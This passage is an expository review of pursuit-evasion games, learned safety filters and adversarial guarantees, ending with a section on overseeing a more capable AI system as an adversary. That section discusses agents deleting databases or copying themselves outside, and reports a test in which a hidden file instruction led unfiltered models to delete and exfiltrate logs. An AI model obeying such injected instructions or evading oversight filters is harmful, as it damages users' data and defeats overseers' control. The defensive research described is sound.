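A neural network that estimates V from the state and the remaining time can replace the grid. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains the network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states, which makes problems with many more variables manageable. Feng and colleagues trained networks on problems with 40 and 80 variables whose structure allows the true answer to be computed. The networks gave a favourable result for about 2 per cent of the states whose true result was unfavourable.

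Their filter for a model racing car takes more than 16,000 inputs, mostly the pixels of an overhead image of the track. In 50 simulated trials, the filtered car had no collisions, even on tracks it had not trained on. Without the filter, it crashed in about half of the trials. On a real track, the filtered car completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered car had three collisions in its first lap. These are measured success rates, and 50 trials without a collision are still consistent with a failure rate of a few per cent.

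Overestimating V can make an unsafe state look safe, while underestimating it only makes the system more cautious. Standard training penalises both errors equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network to keep its estimate below the true value, with an extra penalty to stop it from classifying every state as unsafe. In a game between two aircraft with a three-variable state, the estimate was no higher than the true value in 96 per cent of states, compared with 66 per cent for DeepReach.

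They then used the networks as safety filters. Every run began in a state from which the defender could avoid a collision, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The simple pursuer always turns towards the defender, and the trained one follows a DeepReach network's strategy.

| Filter | 3 variables, simple pursuer | 3 variables, trained pursuer | 6 variables, simple pursuer | 6 variables, trained pursuer |
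|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 21.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepReach | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| ConDR | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 7.8 |

ConDR did much worse in the six-variable game, even though it is the same contest, described by both aircraft's positions and headings instead of their relative position and heading. Its estimate was no higher than the true value in 99 per cent of states, but a filter that is right about nearly every state can still fail often, because a pursuer can steer towards the states where the filter is wrong. A better pursuer than the trained one might have caused more collisions.

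### Checking a learned value

Testing a network at random states gives only a statistical certificate. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time and established, with 99.9 per cent confidence, a bound on the network's error in satisfying the equation that holds for 99 per cent of all combinations. Their mathematical guarantee requires a bound that holds for every combination.

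Feng and colleagues certify sets in which at most 1 per cent of states lead to failure. For a drone described by thirteen variables that has to fly through a gate, they certified 3.65 per cent of all states, while two competing methods certified none. The drone cannot succeed from most of the other states, because it is already falling too fast or is about to. In another test, two cars had to pass each other in a narrow gap. The certificate covered every starting state of interest, but 286 of 100,000 runs still failed.

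Formal verification can rule out such exceptions. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver that either finds a state where the network's error is too large or proves that there is none. If it finds one, the network gets more training and the solver tries again. Once none remains, the method gives one set that certainly contains the true unsafe set and another that certainly lies inside it. This takes a lot of computation.

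*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) combines a faster search for errors with occasional formal checks. But its method first learns a model of the system from data, so a proof about the model applies to the real system only if the model is accurate enough.

*HJ-Gauss* (2026) replaces the grid with random sampling rather than a neural network. Its errors are largest near the edge of the usable part, where a small error is most likely to change the computed winner.

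### When the adversary's speed bound is too low

Even an exact solution guarantees safety only if the adversary's top speed is no higher than assumed. In the chase, suppose the filter is built for a top speed of 9 metres per second, but the adversary can run at 10. Over 30 seconds, this makes V 30 metres too high. A defender 50 metres away appears to have 15 metres to spare, but the adversary can catch it after 22.5 seconds.

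The filter also reacts too late. When the adversary starts 100 metres away, the filter now lets the defender stand still for 7.2 seconds instead of 4.4. By then the adversary is only 27.8 metres away, and it catches the defender 18.6 seconds after the start, more than 11 seconds before help arrives.

If the filter assumes a speed of 8 or less, the computed unsafe set does not grow, so every position outside the capture disc appears safe forever, even though none of them is.

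A safety margin can cover a limited error. Givens and colleagues train their network as if V fell faster than the equation requires, by ε per unit of time. In the chase, an ε of 1 metre per second exactly offsets the 1 metre per second missing from the adversary's speed. In their aircraft tests, they made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same percentage. With margins of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the collision rate stayed level until the change reached about 2, 5 and 10 per cent respectively, then rose. Without a margin, the filter failed almost as quickly as DeepReach.

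The margin also makes the filter more cautious than necessary when the original speed bound was right. If the adversary's top speed equals the defender's, the true unsafe set in the chase never grows. With an ε of 1 metre per second, the radius of the computed set still grows by 30 metres over 30 seconds.

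## Hidden speed, reaction delay and randomised defence

An adversary can deliberately move slowly so that the defender underestimates its top speed. The adversary loses ground while it does this, so the tactic helps only if the defender's mistake gains the adversary more than it lost.

### A turret that has to guess

In *Deception in Differential Games* (2024), Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues study a circular target with a turret at its centre. The turret stops an attacker by pointing at it, but can turn only at a limited rate. Two attackers with the same top speed, either low or high, try to reach the edge of the circle. The turret knows both possible values and sees how fast the attackers are moving, so if either exceeds the low value, the turret learns that their top speed is the high one.

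The following example uses their formulas. Suppose the circle has a radius of 100 metres, the turret turns 57 degrees (one radian) per second, and the attackers' top speed is either 20 or 70 metres per second. One attacker is 57 degrees to the left of the turret's aim and 200 metres from the centre. The other is 57 degrees to the right and 130 metres from the centre.

If the top speed is 20, the right-hand attacker needs at least 1.5 seconds to reach the circle, and the left-hand one needs at least 5. The turret can stop both by turning right first, since it catches the right-hand attacker within about 1.2 seconds and then has time to swing back. If the top speed is 70, the right-hand attacker can get in after 0.43 seconds, before the turret can turn that far. The turret can still stop the left-hand one, but only if it turns left almost immediately. The table shows how many attackers get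 in.

| Turret's choice | Top speed 20 | Top speed 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Right first | 0 | 2 |
| Left first | 1 | 1 |

Fast attackers can exploit this by starting slowly, at 20 metres per second, which carries no risk for them. If the turret turns right, then after about 0.19 seconds it can no longer guarantee stopping the left-hand attacker, and both attackers speed up and get in. Waiting does not help, because within a second the turret can no longer stop two slow attackers or guarantee stopping one fast one.

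From many other starting positions, deception does not help the attackers. The turret may be able to stop both attackers even at the higher speed, or exactly one at either speed. If it cannot stop any fast attacker, it loses nothing by assuming that they are slow. If the best attacker to deal with first is the same at both speeds, the turret can turn that way without knowing the attackers' true speed.

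The turret can sometimes avoid guessing even when the two speeds call for opposite turns. There may be a range of directions from which it could stop whichever fast attacker it chose. This range narrows from both ends as the attackers approach slowly, and the turret has to turn into it before it closes. With speeds of 20 and 70, the turret can reach a range 20 degrees wide if the middle is no more than 35 degrees away. If it cannot reach the range in time, the attackers can force it to guess. Shishika and colleagues map the outcomes for different positions of one attacker and conclude that such dilemmas are not rare.

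### A pedestrian who starts slowly

In the car-and-pedestrian game, the slower player can mislead the faster one. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* lets the pedestrian switch once, from the lower of two speeds to the higher. The car assumes that the highest speed it has seen so far is the pedestrian's top speed.

In the paper's example, the pedestrian can move at 0.2 or 0.3 times the car's speed, and the capture radius is half the car's turning radius. The pedestrian starts about two turning radii to the side of the car and slightly behind it. The car should first turn away to make room if the pedestrian's top speed is 0.3, but turn straight towards the pedestrian if it is 0.2. The pedestrian therefore starts at 0.2, waits for the car to commit to the wrong turn, and then speeds up. This delays capture from 17 seconds to 20. The pedestrian cannot escape, because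 escape at a speed of 0.3 is possible only if the capture radius is below about 0.045 turning radii.

Deception never helps the pedestrian from positions where the car should turn towards the pedestrian at both pedestrian speeds. The car then makes the same turn for either speed, until it points at the place where the pedestrian started, and finishes with a straight chase. In the example, every second that the pedestrian spends at the lower speed during the turn would make capture about 0.14 seconds earlier.

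### Two attackers with different speeds

In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information*, a single defender must touch attackers to stop them from reaching a straight border. The attackers' top speeds can differ, and the defender knows only a lower bound on each.

Each attacker has a critical speed, the highest top speed at which the defender could stop it if it came alone. Suppose the defender has a speed of 1 and starts 5 units from the border. An attacker starts 3 units from the border and 2 units to one side of the defender. The attacker's Apollonius disc just touches the border when its speed v satisfies

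5v² + 2√2·v = 3,

so its critical speed is about 0.54. In the paper's example, the defender knows only that this attacker can manage at least 0.3. In one of the two cases plotted, its true top speed is 0.61, and it can get through whatever the defender does.

Hidden speeds can change the best order of capture only if both attackers' known minimum speeds are below their critical speeds. If one attacker's minimum is above its critical speed, that attacker can get through, and the defender should go after the other. Deception is also pointless if both attackers' true speeds are above their critical speeds, because the defender cannot stop either.

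Attackers can gain by hiding their top speeds when the defender would have to head in two very different directions to keep both critical speeds from falling. If an attacker with a critical speed of 0.54 approaches at 0.3, the defender has to head within about 56 degrees of the best interception course to stop the critical speed from falling. If this is true of both attackers and their best interception courses are more than 113 degrees apart, at least one critical speed must fall. The defender is then betting that this attacker's top speed isn't between the new critical speed and the old one. If it is, the attacker can speed up and get through.

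Two attackers that could get one through at full speed may move slowly for so long that the defender can catch both, so they have to speed up before that happens. Even so, the positions that create a dilemma cover a large part of the map in both plotted cases.

### Why a guarantee needs an upper bound

An adversary's observed speed is only a lower bound on its top speed. Proof that the border attacker's top speed is below 0.54 would show that the defender can stop it, but watching it move at 0.3 for an hour would not provide that proof. The proof has to come from something other than the attacker's behaviour, such as the power of its engine.

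As with the pursuer that Dorothy and colleagues describe, the speed bound need not be exact, as long as it is not too low. If the turret assumes a top speed of 70, it is guaranteed to stop one attacker whether the attackers are fast or slow, but it gives up the chance to stop two slow ones.

If the defender sets its bound on the attacker's speed too high, it may have no guarantee left. A border defender that allows for speeds of up to 0.6 cannot be sure of stopping the attacker in the example, even if the attacker's true top speed is 0.4. A high bound can also delay capture. If the car assumes that the pedestrian is almost as fast as itself, it may turn the wrong way at the start, so it cannot ensure the fastest capture.

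### Acting on old information

Even a defender that knows the adversary's top speed may see its position late. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay*, study defenders whose information about the attackers is τ seconds old. An attacker with top speed v could by now be anywhere within vτ of the place where the defender sees it. The defender can be sure of having the attacker within its reach r only if the old position is no further away than

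r − vτ.

If the defender has a reach of 50 metres and the attacker moves at 20 metres per second, a reaction delay of 1 second leaves 30 metres of reach that the defender can count on. A delay of 2 seconds leaves 10 metres, and one of 2.5 seconds leaves none. With a longer delay, the defender could stand where it sees the attacker and still miss. If the attacker moves at 40 metres per second, a delay of 1.25 seconds is enough to eliminate the reach.

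Being faster does not solve this problem for the defender. Zhao and colleagues consider only defenders that are faster than the attackers, and still have to assume r > vτ. Otherwise a defender could follow the attacker's old positions forever without catching it.

The delay also makes the defender start late. Suppose a defender with a reach of 50 metres and a speed of 16 metres per second starts 130 metres from a target point. It needs 5 seconds to bring the target within reach, so it gets there in time if an attacker moving at 20 metres per second starts at least 100 metres from the target. If the defender starts one second late, the attacker has to start at least 120 metres away. Once the defender is in position, the delay does no further harm if the defender automatically stops anything that comes within reach, but it still matters if the defender has to aim at what it sees.

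A delayed defender is also easier to predict. Its moves over the next τ seconds depend on where the attacker has already been, so an attacker that knows the defender's strategy can work out those moves in advance. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, a defender that steers for the attacker's last seen position lets the attacker come within 1.26 units of the target, while the best strategy keeps the attacker at least 1.34 units away.

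### Moving at random

Delay can protect a slow defender when the adversary has to act on old information. Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* describes a ship on a line that must move one step left or right each time unit. A bomber can drop its only bomb on any point, but the bomb takes two time units to fall. A bomber that knows the ship's route in advance is certain to hit it.

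Suppose the ship instead reverses direction at random, with probability p at each move. After two moves, it is two steps ahead with probability (1 − p)², back where it started with probability p, and two steps behind with probability p(1 − p). If p is 1/2, the bomber can hit the ship half the time by aiming at its present position. The ship does better by reversing less often. When p is 0.382, it is equally likely to be two steps ahead or back where it started, and the bomber has at most a 38.2 per cent chance of hitting it, wherever it aims. This holds even if the bomber knows p, as long as it cannot predict each random choice. The ship can therefore guarantee a minimum chance of survival, but it cannot guarantee that it will survive.

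Hiding can also help a slow pursuer. In Isaacs's princess-and-monster game, both players are in a completely dark room whose shape they know. The monster catches the princess if it comes within a small distance of her. *A Property of Random Walks on a Cycle Graph* (2015) describes the monster as moving at a constant speed, while the princess can move as fast as she likes. She could always keep away from the monster if she could see it, but in the dark she may run into it.

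*Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) credits Gal with the solution for rectangular rooms and Fitzgerald with its extension to all convex ones. In Gal's solution, the princess goes to a random place, waits there for a while, and then goes to another. If she waits too long, the monster has time to search the room systematically, and if she moves too often, she is more likely to run into it. The monster divides the room into narrow strips and searches them in random order, sometimes returning to one it has already searched.

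With reach r and speed v, the monster searches an area of about 2rv per second. If the room is large compared with the monster's reach and has area A, the search takes about A/(2rv) seconds on average. For a room 100 metres square, a reach of 1 metre and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. The princess has about a 14 per cent chance of still being free after twice that time, so the monster cannot guarantee capture by any fixed deadline.

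*Hunter, Cauchy Rabbit, and Optimal Kakeya Sets* (Babichenko, Peres and colleagues, 2012) studies a similar game on a circle of n places. In each step, the hunter can move by at most one place, while the rabbit can jump anywhere. Neither sees the other. A hunter that walks round the circle and occasionally reverses takes on the order of n^(3/2) steps on average to catch a rabbit that exploits this pattern. The hunter can reduce this to the order of n log n by choosing a random starting point and a random constant speed for each round of n steps.

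If the game continued after a capture, the hunter and rabbit would meet once on average in such a round, whatever the rabbit does. But the rabbit can bunch these meetings together, so that most rounds have none and a few have several. The hunter's chance of catching the rabbit in a given round is then only of the order of 1/log n. The hunter can keep starting new rounds, however, so it will almost surely catch the rabbit eventually.

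A pursuer can benefit from randomness even if its position is visible. Isler, Kannan and Khanna, in *Locating and capturing an Evader in a polygonal environment*, show that a single pursuer can find an evader of any speed in any polygon without holes, even if the evader always knows where the pursuer is, provided it does not know the pursuer's next random choices. Without randomness, some polygons with n corners require on the order of log n pursuers to guarantee finding the evader, according to *Capturing an Evader in Polygonal Environments* (2011).

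### Repeated attempts

Repetition helps whichever side needs to succeed only once. A hunter with a 20 per cent chance of catching the rabbit in each round has only about a 1 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row. The ship has to survive every bomb, so its chance of survival falls from 61.8 per cent against one bomb to 0.8 per cent against ten, if the bomber sees the ship's position again before each drop.

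A defence that stops 99 per cent of independent attempts has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of stopping 100 attempts in a row. The chance falls below half at 69 attempts and is about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 100, the defence would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of individual attempts.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the defence fails only because of a power cut that happens on one day in a hundred, and all 100 attempts come on the same day, it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. The figures also do not apply if the adversary knows a manoeuvre that always works.

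## Evidence from interceptors, robots and animals

An interceptor that has to stop a faster missile is a slower defender with imperfect sensors and controls that take time to respond. Engineers can add these handicaps one at a time in simulation and measure how much of the defender's advantage in position, agility or reach remains.

### Two ways to meet a faster target

A slower interceptor cannot catch a faster target from behind, because the gap between them keeps growing. It can meet a target that is coming towards it, but only if the target's course is close enough to the line between them. Let θ be the angle between that course and the line from the target to the interceptor. As in the game of two cars, the interceptor has to match the target's speed across that line, which it can do only if

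sin θ ≤ ν.

The limit, arcsin ν, is also the angle that a slower pursuer covers on either side when it helps to surround an evader. It is about 42 degrees for an interceptor at 1,000 metres per second and a target at 1,500.

Within this angle, the interceptor has two collision courses, which *Collision-geometry-based optimal guidance for high-speed target* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls head-on and head-pursuit. On the head-on course, the interceptor flies towards the target. On the head-pursuit course, it flies ahead of the target in roughly the same direction and lets the target catch up. If the target in the example starts 10 kilometres away and flies straight at the interceptor, they meet after 4 seconds on the head-on course and 20 seconds on the head-pursuit course.

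Most homing missiles use some form of proportional navigation, which turns the missile at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates. In *Analysis of a Retro-PN Guidance Law*, Ghosh, Ghose and Raha study a version that turns the missile the opposite way, which leads it onto the head-pursuit course. They prove exactly when this works against a target at least as fast as the missile. In their simulation, an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second hits a target flying at 1,500 metres per second on a course 27 degrees off the line of sight. But the proof assumes that the target never turns. At these speeds, a target that turns more than 42 degrees away from the line of sight leaves the interceptor with no collision course, although it may also be turning away from the place it was meant to strike.

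*Research on Head Pursuit Interception Strategy for Hypersonic Target* (2023) applies the head-pursuit approach to targets that typically fly faster than Mach 6. A head-on meeting at such speeds leaves the interceptor little time to respond to a turn. In one simulation the target flies straight, and in the other it weaves at up to 5 g. The interceptor can turn at up to 15 g and has slowed to about Mach 1.8 by the end. Both times it comes within 10 metres of the target, which counts as success, after about 171 seconds. Against a target at Mach 6, an interceptor at Mach 1.8 has an angle limit of only 17 degrees, so it depends heavily on being in the right place beforehand. The two simulations show that such an interception is possible, but not how often it would work.

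### Control lag and exact hits

When a missile's autopilot commands a turn, the sideways acceleration takes time to build up, a lag that Cockayne's theorem does not include. Engineers describe the lag by a time constant, τ, which is how long the acceleration takes to reach about 63 per cent of the commanded value.

Hayoun and Shima include the lag for players that are already close to a collision course and have perfect information. If a player commands its full sideways acceleration a with a short time t left, it can shift its path by about at³/(6τ). What counts in the last moments is therefore a/τ. With P for the pursuer and E for the evader, the pursuer can guarantee an exact hit from at least some starting positions if

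a_P/τ_P > a_E/τ_E,

or if the two sides are equal and a_P is at least as large as a_E. Otherwise it has no guarantee from any start. An interceptor that can manage 30 g with a lag of 0.2 seconds fails this test against a target that can manage only 10 g with a lag of 0.05 seconds.

A target with no lag can always avoid an exact hit by an interceptor that has some, but the miss may be small. Suppose the target can pull 10 g instantly and the interceptor can pull 30 g with a lag of 0.2 seconds. If they start on a perfect head-on collision course and both play their best, Hayoun and Shima's equations give a miss of about 43 centimetres. Halving the lag cuts the miss to a quarter, about 11 centimetres. A lagging interceptor can therefore still guarantee success if it can stop the target from slightly farther away than the miss distance.

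Lower speed makes the test harder to pass because the test uses only acceleration across the line of sight. A slower interceptor has to point further away from that line than its target does, so less of its sideways acceleration acts across it. At three-quarters of the target's speed, the interceptor needs 1.16 times the target's sideways acceleration to match the target's acceleration across the line when the target's course is 30 degrees off it, and 2.1 times when the course is 45 degrees off. If the course is exactly head-on, the interceptor needs no extra acceleration.

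### How often simulated interceptors miss

Gaudet, Furfaro and Linares (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Angle-Only Intercept Guidance of Maneuvering Targets*, used trial and error to train a guidance system for an interceptor flying at 3,000 metres per second against a target flying at 4,000. The interceptor started 50 to 55 kilometres from the target, nearly head-on, so it had a little over 7 seconds to reach it. The target dodged at up to 5 g, at random times and for random periods. Coming within 50 centimetres counted as a hit.

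The interceptor's thrusters are twice as powerful as the target's, and it needs that advantage. It updates its commands every tenth of a second. At 5 g, the target can move 25 centimetres sideways in one such interval and 98 centimetres in two. The trained system receives only the direction to the target and that direction's rate of change. It was still slightly more accurate than a conventional rule given the target's exact position, velocity and acceleration, though it used slightly more fuel. The simulation leaves out gravity, decoys and control of the missile's orientation.

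In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Meta-Learning for Interception of Maneuvering Exoatmospheric Targets with Parasitic Attitude Loop*, Gaudet, Furfaro and colleagues (2020) added sensor lag, thruster lag, measurement errors and a centre of mass that shifts as the missile burns fuel. The trained system still came close to the accuracy of a conventional rule that had perfect information and none of these handicaps. The interceptor again had twice the target's acceleration. Both studies drew the target's manoeuvres from set patterns, so neither tested a target that looks for the interceptor's weaknesses.

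An average miss distance may not show how often an interceptor fails. *Feedback Linearization-based Guidance Law for Guaranteed Interception* (2025) compares three guidance rules in simulated head-on engagements.

| Guidance rule | Average miss (metres) | Failures (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the rotation of the line of sight | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Proportional navigation | 8.44 | 1.34 |
| Controls the distance to the target | 9.29 | 19.1 |

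The last two rules have similar average misses, but one fails about 14 times as often as the other.

*Feedback Linearization-Based Guidance with Zero-Dynamics Correction for Guaranteed Interception* (2026) reports simulations with evading targets. In head-on engagements, the line-of-sight rule never failed, while proportional navigation failed in 5.4 per cent of runs. In another scenario, the two rules failed in 0.3 and 0.5 per cent of runs respectively. The 0.3 per cent failure rate means that the line-of-sight rule does not guarantee interception from every starting condition in the simulation, despite the word "guaranteed" in the title. These tests compare guidance rules and do not isolate the effect of the interceptor being slower than its target.

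### People following a computed pursuit

Experiments with people test whether a strategy still works despite real measurement errors. In *Safe-Reachable Area Cooperative Pursuit*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues designed a strategy in which each pursuer tries to shrink the area that the evader can reach before any pursuer. They then had human players follow it using a display of that area.

When the players move at equal speed in an arena with no inward corners, a straight line halfway between a pursuer and the evader separates the area the evader can reach first from the area the pursuer can reach first. The pursuer heads for the midpoint of the part of this line inside the arena. With only one pursuer, the evader can keep its area from shrinking only by heading for the same midpoint, which brings the two closer together. Huang and colleagues prove that pursuers who follow this rule always catch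 the evader in finite time.

The human pursuers caught the evader despite GPS errors and communication delays, so the strategy can work under such conditions, although its proof assumes exact positions. The method is designed for pursuers at least as fast as the evader, so the trial is not evidence that a slower team could succeed.

Position errors can put a slower defender at a greater disadvantage than their size suggests. Suppose a defender and an attacker race to a fixed target point, and the defender's estimated position may be wrong by up to 3 metres. The defender may then have to travel up to 3 metres further than expected. If it is half as fast as the attacker, the attacker must start 6 metres further away for the defender to be certain of winning.

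### When a sharp turn saves slower prey

Biologists have their own version of the pedestrian's sidestep. In a model that Howland published in 1974, a predator is close behind its prey when the prey turns as sharply as it can. The prey gets further to the side if its sideways acceleration, v²/R, is larger than the predator's, which means that

(prey's speed / predator's speed)² > prey's turning radius / predator's turning radius.

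Prey with 70 per cent of the predator's speed needs a turning radius less than 49 per cent of the predator's.

*Predator versus prey* applies Howland's model to Eleonora's falcon, which hunts other birds in flight, and finds that the falcon usually wins the turning contest against the prey species considered. Swifts, however, can climb at least as fast as the falcon and usually try to escape upwards instead of turning.

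The effects of speed and agility are easier to separate in simulated prey than in living animals. In simulated predator-prey games, slow prey can escape if they are highly manoeuvrable, while clumsy prey escape only if they are fast.

### Lions, zebras, cheetahs and impalas

For *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018) fitted wild animals in northern Botswana with collars that recorded their position, speed and acceleration. The table gives the number of animals, the number of runs and two measures of speed. The first measure is the 98th percentile, which leaves out rare extremes.

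| | Cheetah | Impala | Lion | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Runs | 520 | 515 | 2,726 | 1,801 |
| 98th-percentile speed (metres per second) | 19.9 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Highest speed (metres per second) | 23.8 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 13.8 |

Cheetahs could also accelerate 50 per cent faster than impalas, and lions 24 per cent faster than zebras. Both predators could slow down about 70 per cent faster than their prey, but their advantage in turning was only 15 per cent for cheetahs and 10 per cent for lions.

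In Howland's model, even this small lead means the prey cannot be certain of escaping. If the lead holds at the 98th-percentile speeds, the impala's turning radius is about 55 per cent of the cheetah's, but it would have to be below 48 per cent to guarantee escape. The zebra's is about 64 per cent of the lion's and would have to be below 58 per cent. By Cockayne's theorem, an ideal predator with these advantages could catch its prey from any starting position, although real prey often escape.

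One reason is that predators react late. Suppose both animals can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, and the predator takes 0.3 seconds to respond to a turn. By then the prey has moved 45 centimetres to the side and is moving sideways at 3 metres per second. After another 0.3 seconds, with both turning equally hard, the prey is 1.35 metres to the side of the predator. The delay can therefore give the prey a gap even if it can't turn harder than the predator.

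According to AFP's *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey* (2018), no collared predator chased a collared prey animal during the fieldwork. Wilson and colleagues therefore used the collar measurements to simulate the last two strides of a hunt. In the simulation, the prey can accelerate in any direction on each stride, up to the limits measured for its species. The predator keeps its course for the first stride and responds on the second to what the prey did on the first.

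In this model, prey does better to turn than to flee at top speed. At top speed it cannot accelerate forwards, so the predator can predict its path more easily. At moderate speed it has more options, and it can turn in a smaller circle than a faster predator with the same sideways acceleration. The predator's best speed is only slightly above the prey's. The collared animals did use moderate speeds, and the prey turned often but seldom sped up or slowed down sharply. This fits the model, in which prey does best by competing where the predator's lead is smallest.

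Wilson and colleagues define the probability of capture as the share of the area the prey could reach in two strides that the predator could also reach. This assumes the prey is equally likely to go anywhere in that area. Prey that always headed for the part outside the predator's reach would survive those two strides every time, as long as the predator did not learn to expect it. So a prey animal can have a safe move even when the calculated probability of capture is high.

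The speeds in the table are also lower limits on what the animals can do. The fastest lion ran nearly 50 per cent faster than the lions' 98th percentile speed. Prey animals are rarely chased, so they may have had little reason to run at full speed while wearing a collar. Wilson and colleagues tried to correct for this by excluding steady strides, but seven impalas and seven zebras are still a small sample.

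The two-stride model predicts that a single African wild dog chasing an impala will succeed in 8.2 per cent of hunts, but the actual rate was 15.5 per cent. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to dogs catching impalas opportunistically rather than in one-on-one chases.

The impalas survived about 84 per cent of hunts by a faster predator, but this does not mean that they were guaranteed to survive any of them. A survival rate also includes hunts in which the predator tires, misjudges a turn or gives up because the effort is no longer worthwhile.

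## What can be proved when the adversary is a more capable AI system

When a person or a weak AI model oversees a more capable AI system, the overseer is the defender and the system is the adversary. The overseer does not have to believe the system is hostile, but a guarantee has to hold even if it is.

### Translating the game

Four coordinates describe the state of a chase on a flat surface. For an AI agent working on a company's computers, the state would include the files, the agent's permissions, everything it has read and written, and what its users believe. Failure would be a set of unacceptable states, such as those where the agent has deleted a database or copied itself to an outside server. The safety margin could be the amount of money in an account above some minimum.

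Speed is harder to translate. In the proofs, top speed limits where the adversary can be a moment later, and a capability gap measured on a test sets no such limit. The counterpart for an AI system is a list of everything it can do next and everything that could result. If that list is complete, the system's intelligence makes no further difference, because the proof already assumes that the adversary always picks the best option. A guard whose reach covers the whole target can protect it from an attacker of any speed. Similarly, a system that can only switch a lamp on and off can do no more harm than the lamp can, however clever the system is. Extra capability threatens the guarantee when it gives the system options that are missing from the list.

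### A safety game between a person and an AI system

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, set up a game of this kind with the roles reversed. The AI system is the defender, and the adversary is an imaginary user who does the most damaging thing a real user might plausibly do. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put the kernels in a bowl does no harm at that moment, but the child may use a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. The chatbot avoids the danger if it specifies a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

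Let z be the AI system's internal representation of the situation and ℓ(z) its safety margin, which is negative in a failure. The value of the game is

V(z) = max over AI strategies of min over user strategies of the smallest future ℓ.

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi value without a time limit, and Bajcsy and Fisac use it to build a safety filter for conversation. If an answer would leave a fallback strategy unable to prevent failure, the filter substitutes the fallback's answer. They prove that if the fallback is safe at the start and the filter correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed, the system never enters the failure set. This holds whatever main strategy the AI system uses and whatever the user does within an assumed set of actions. The fallback does not have to be the best available, but a poor one makes the filter intervene more often.

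The designers choose the assumed set of human behaviours. If it contains everything a person could do, the AI system has to be extremely cautious. If it leaves out, say, deliberate recklessness by someone who knows the danger, the guarantee doesn't cover that behaviour. The failure set also contains only failures that the AI system can recognise, and a chatbot may not notice that it has harmed someone psychologically. Because the guarantee depends on learned models, and nobody can state exactly how wrong they may be, Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

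To oversee a more capable AI system, we have to treat it, rather than the user, as the adversary, so the proof needs a bound on the system's actions. This change takes away two advantages. The filter relies on the AI system's own internal representation of the situation, which an overseer cannot trust if that system is the adversary. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect their filter to get better as AI models improve, because the improvement helps the defender, but with the roles swapped, better models also help the adversary.

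### A guardrail trained on consequences

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter of this type for AI agents that read and write text. Most guardrails for language models only block outputs that look harmful, which is little use when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, because doing nothing also leads to a crash. They trained their filter, a one-billion-parameter language model called ReGuard, to predict whether the agent is heading for a failure and to choose a safer action in time.

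In one test, the models steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The table gives the percentage of runs.

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the exact positions | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5 | 59.4 |

The same filter protected agents larger than the one it was trained with. In a shopping task, it had to remove items from a cart until the total was below $50. It succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o.

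ReGuard tends to err by treating unsafe actions as safe. It flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery strategy failed to save the car. Pandya and colleagues' method also requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly, and a fixed definition of failure. The agents in these tests were not trying to defeat the filter, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an agent that looks for its mistakes.

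### A bound that holds for every model

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) obtain a bound that covers an agent looking for mistakes. They make the game much smaller by reducing the state to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation for a change. The agent acts by calling tools, such as a command that deletes a file, and in each state the filter allows certain tool calls and blocks the rest. The agent can always stop and hand over to a person, which counts as safe.

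Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of irreversible harm within k more calls from state s. It is 1 if the harm has already happened, and 0 if the agent has stopped or has no calls left. In every other case,

V_k(s) = max over allowed calls of the average of V_(k−1)(next state),

where the average weights each possible next state by its probability. Taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent always makes the most dangerous call the filter allows. Suppose that every allowed call has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm. Then no agent, whatever its capability, can raise the risk over ten calls above 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 per cent.

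The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs, and the calculation uses the worst values consistent with those logs. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei built several filters from 4,000 runs of a well-behaved agent that never took either of two dangerous routes. One filter treated the frequencies in the logs as the true probabilities, so it gave the dangerous routes a probability of zero, certified that there was no risk, and blocked nothing. An adversarial agent caused harm every time. Their own filter assumes the worst about any call missing from the logs. It blocked 4.2 per cent of the combinations of state and call, and the adversarial agent never caused harm. A competent agent still completed its task 99 per cent of the time.

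They then put a scripted agent and six versions of the language model Qwen2.5 behind one filter. In about a quarter of the runs, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete the company's logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the worst model caused harm in 84.7 per cent of its runs. With it, the seven agents caused no harm in a total of 1,050 runs. Those runs alone would show only that the average risk for these seven agents is probably below 0.3 per cent. The calculated bound also covers untested agents, so a company can change models without recalculating it.

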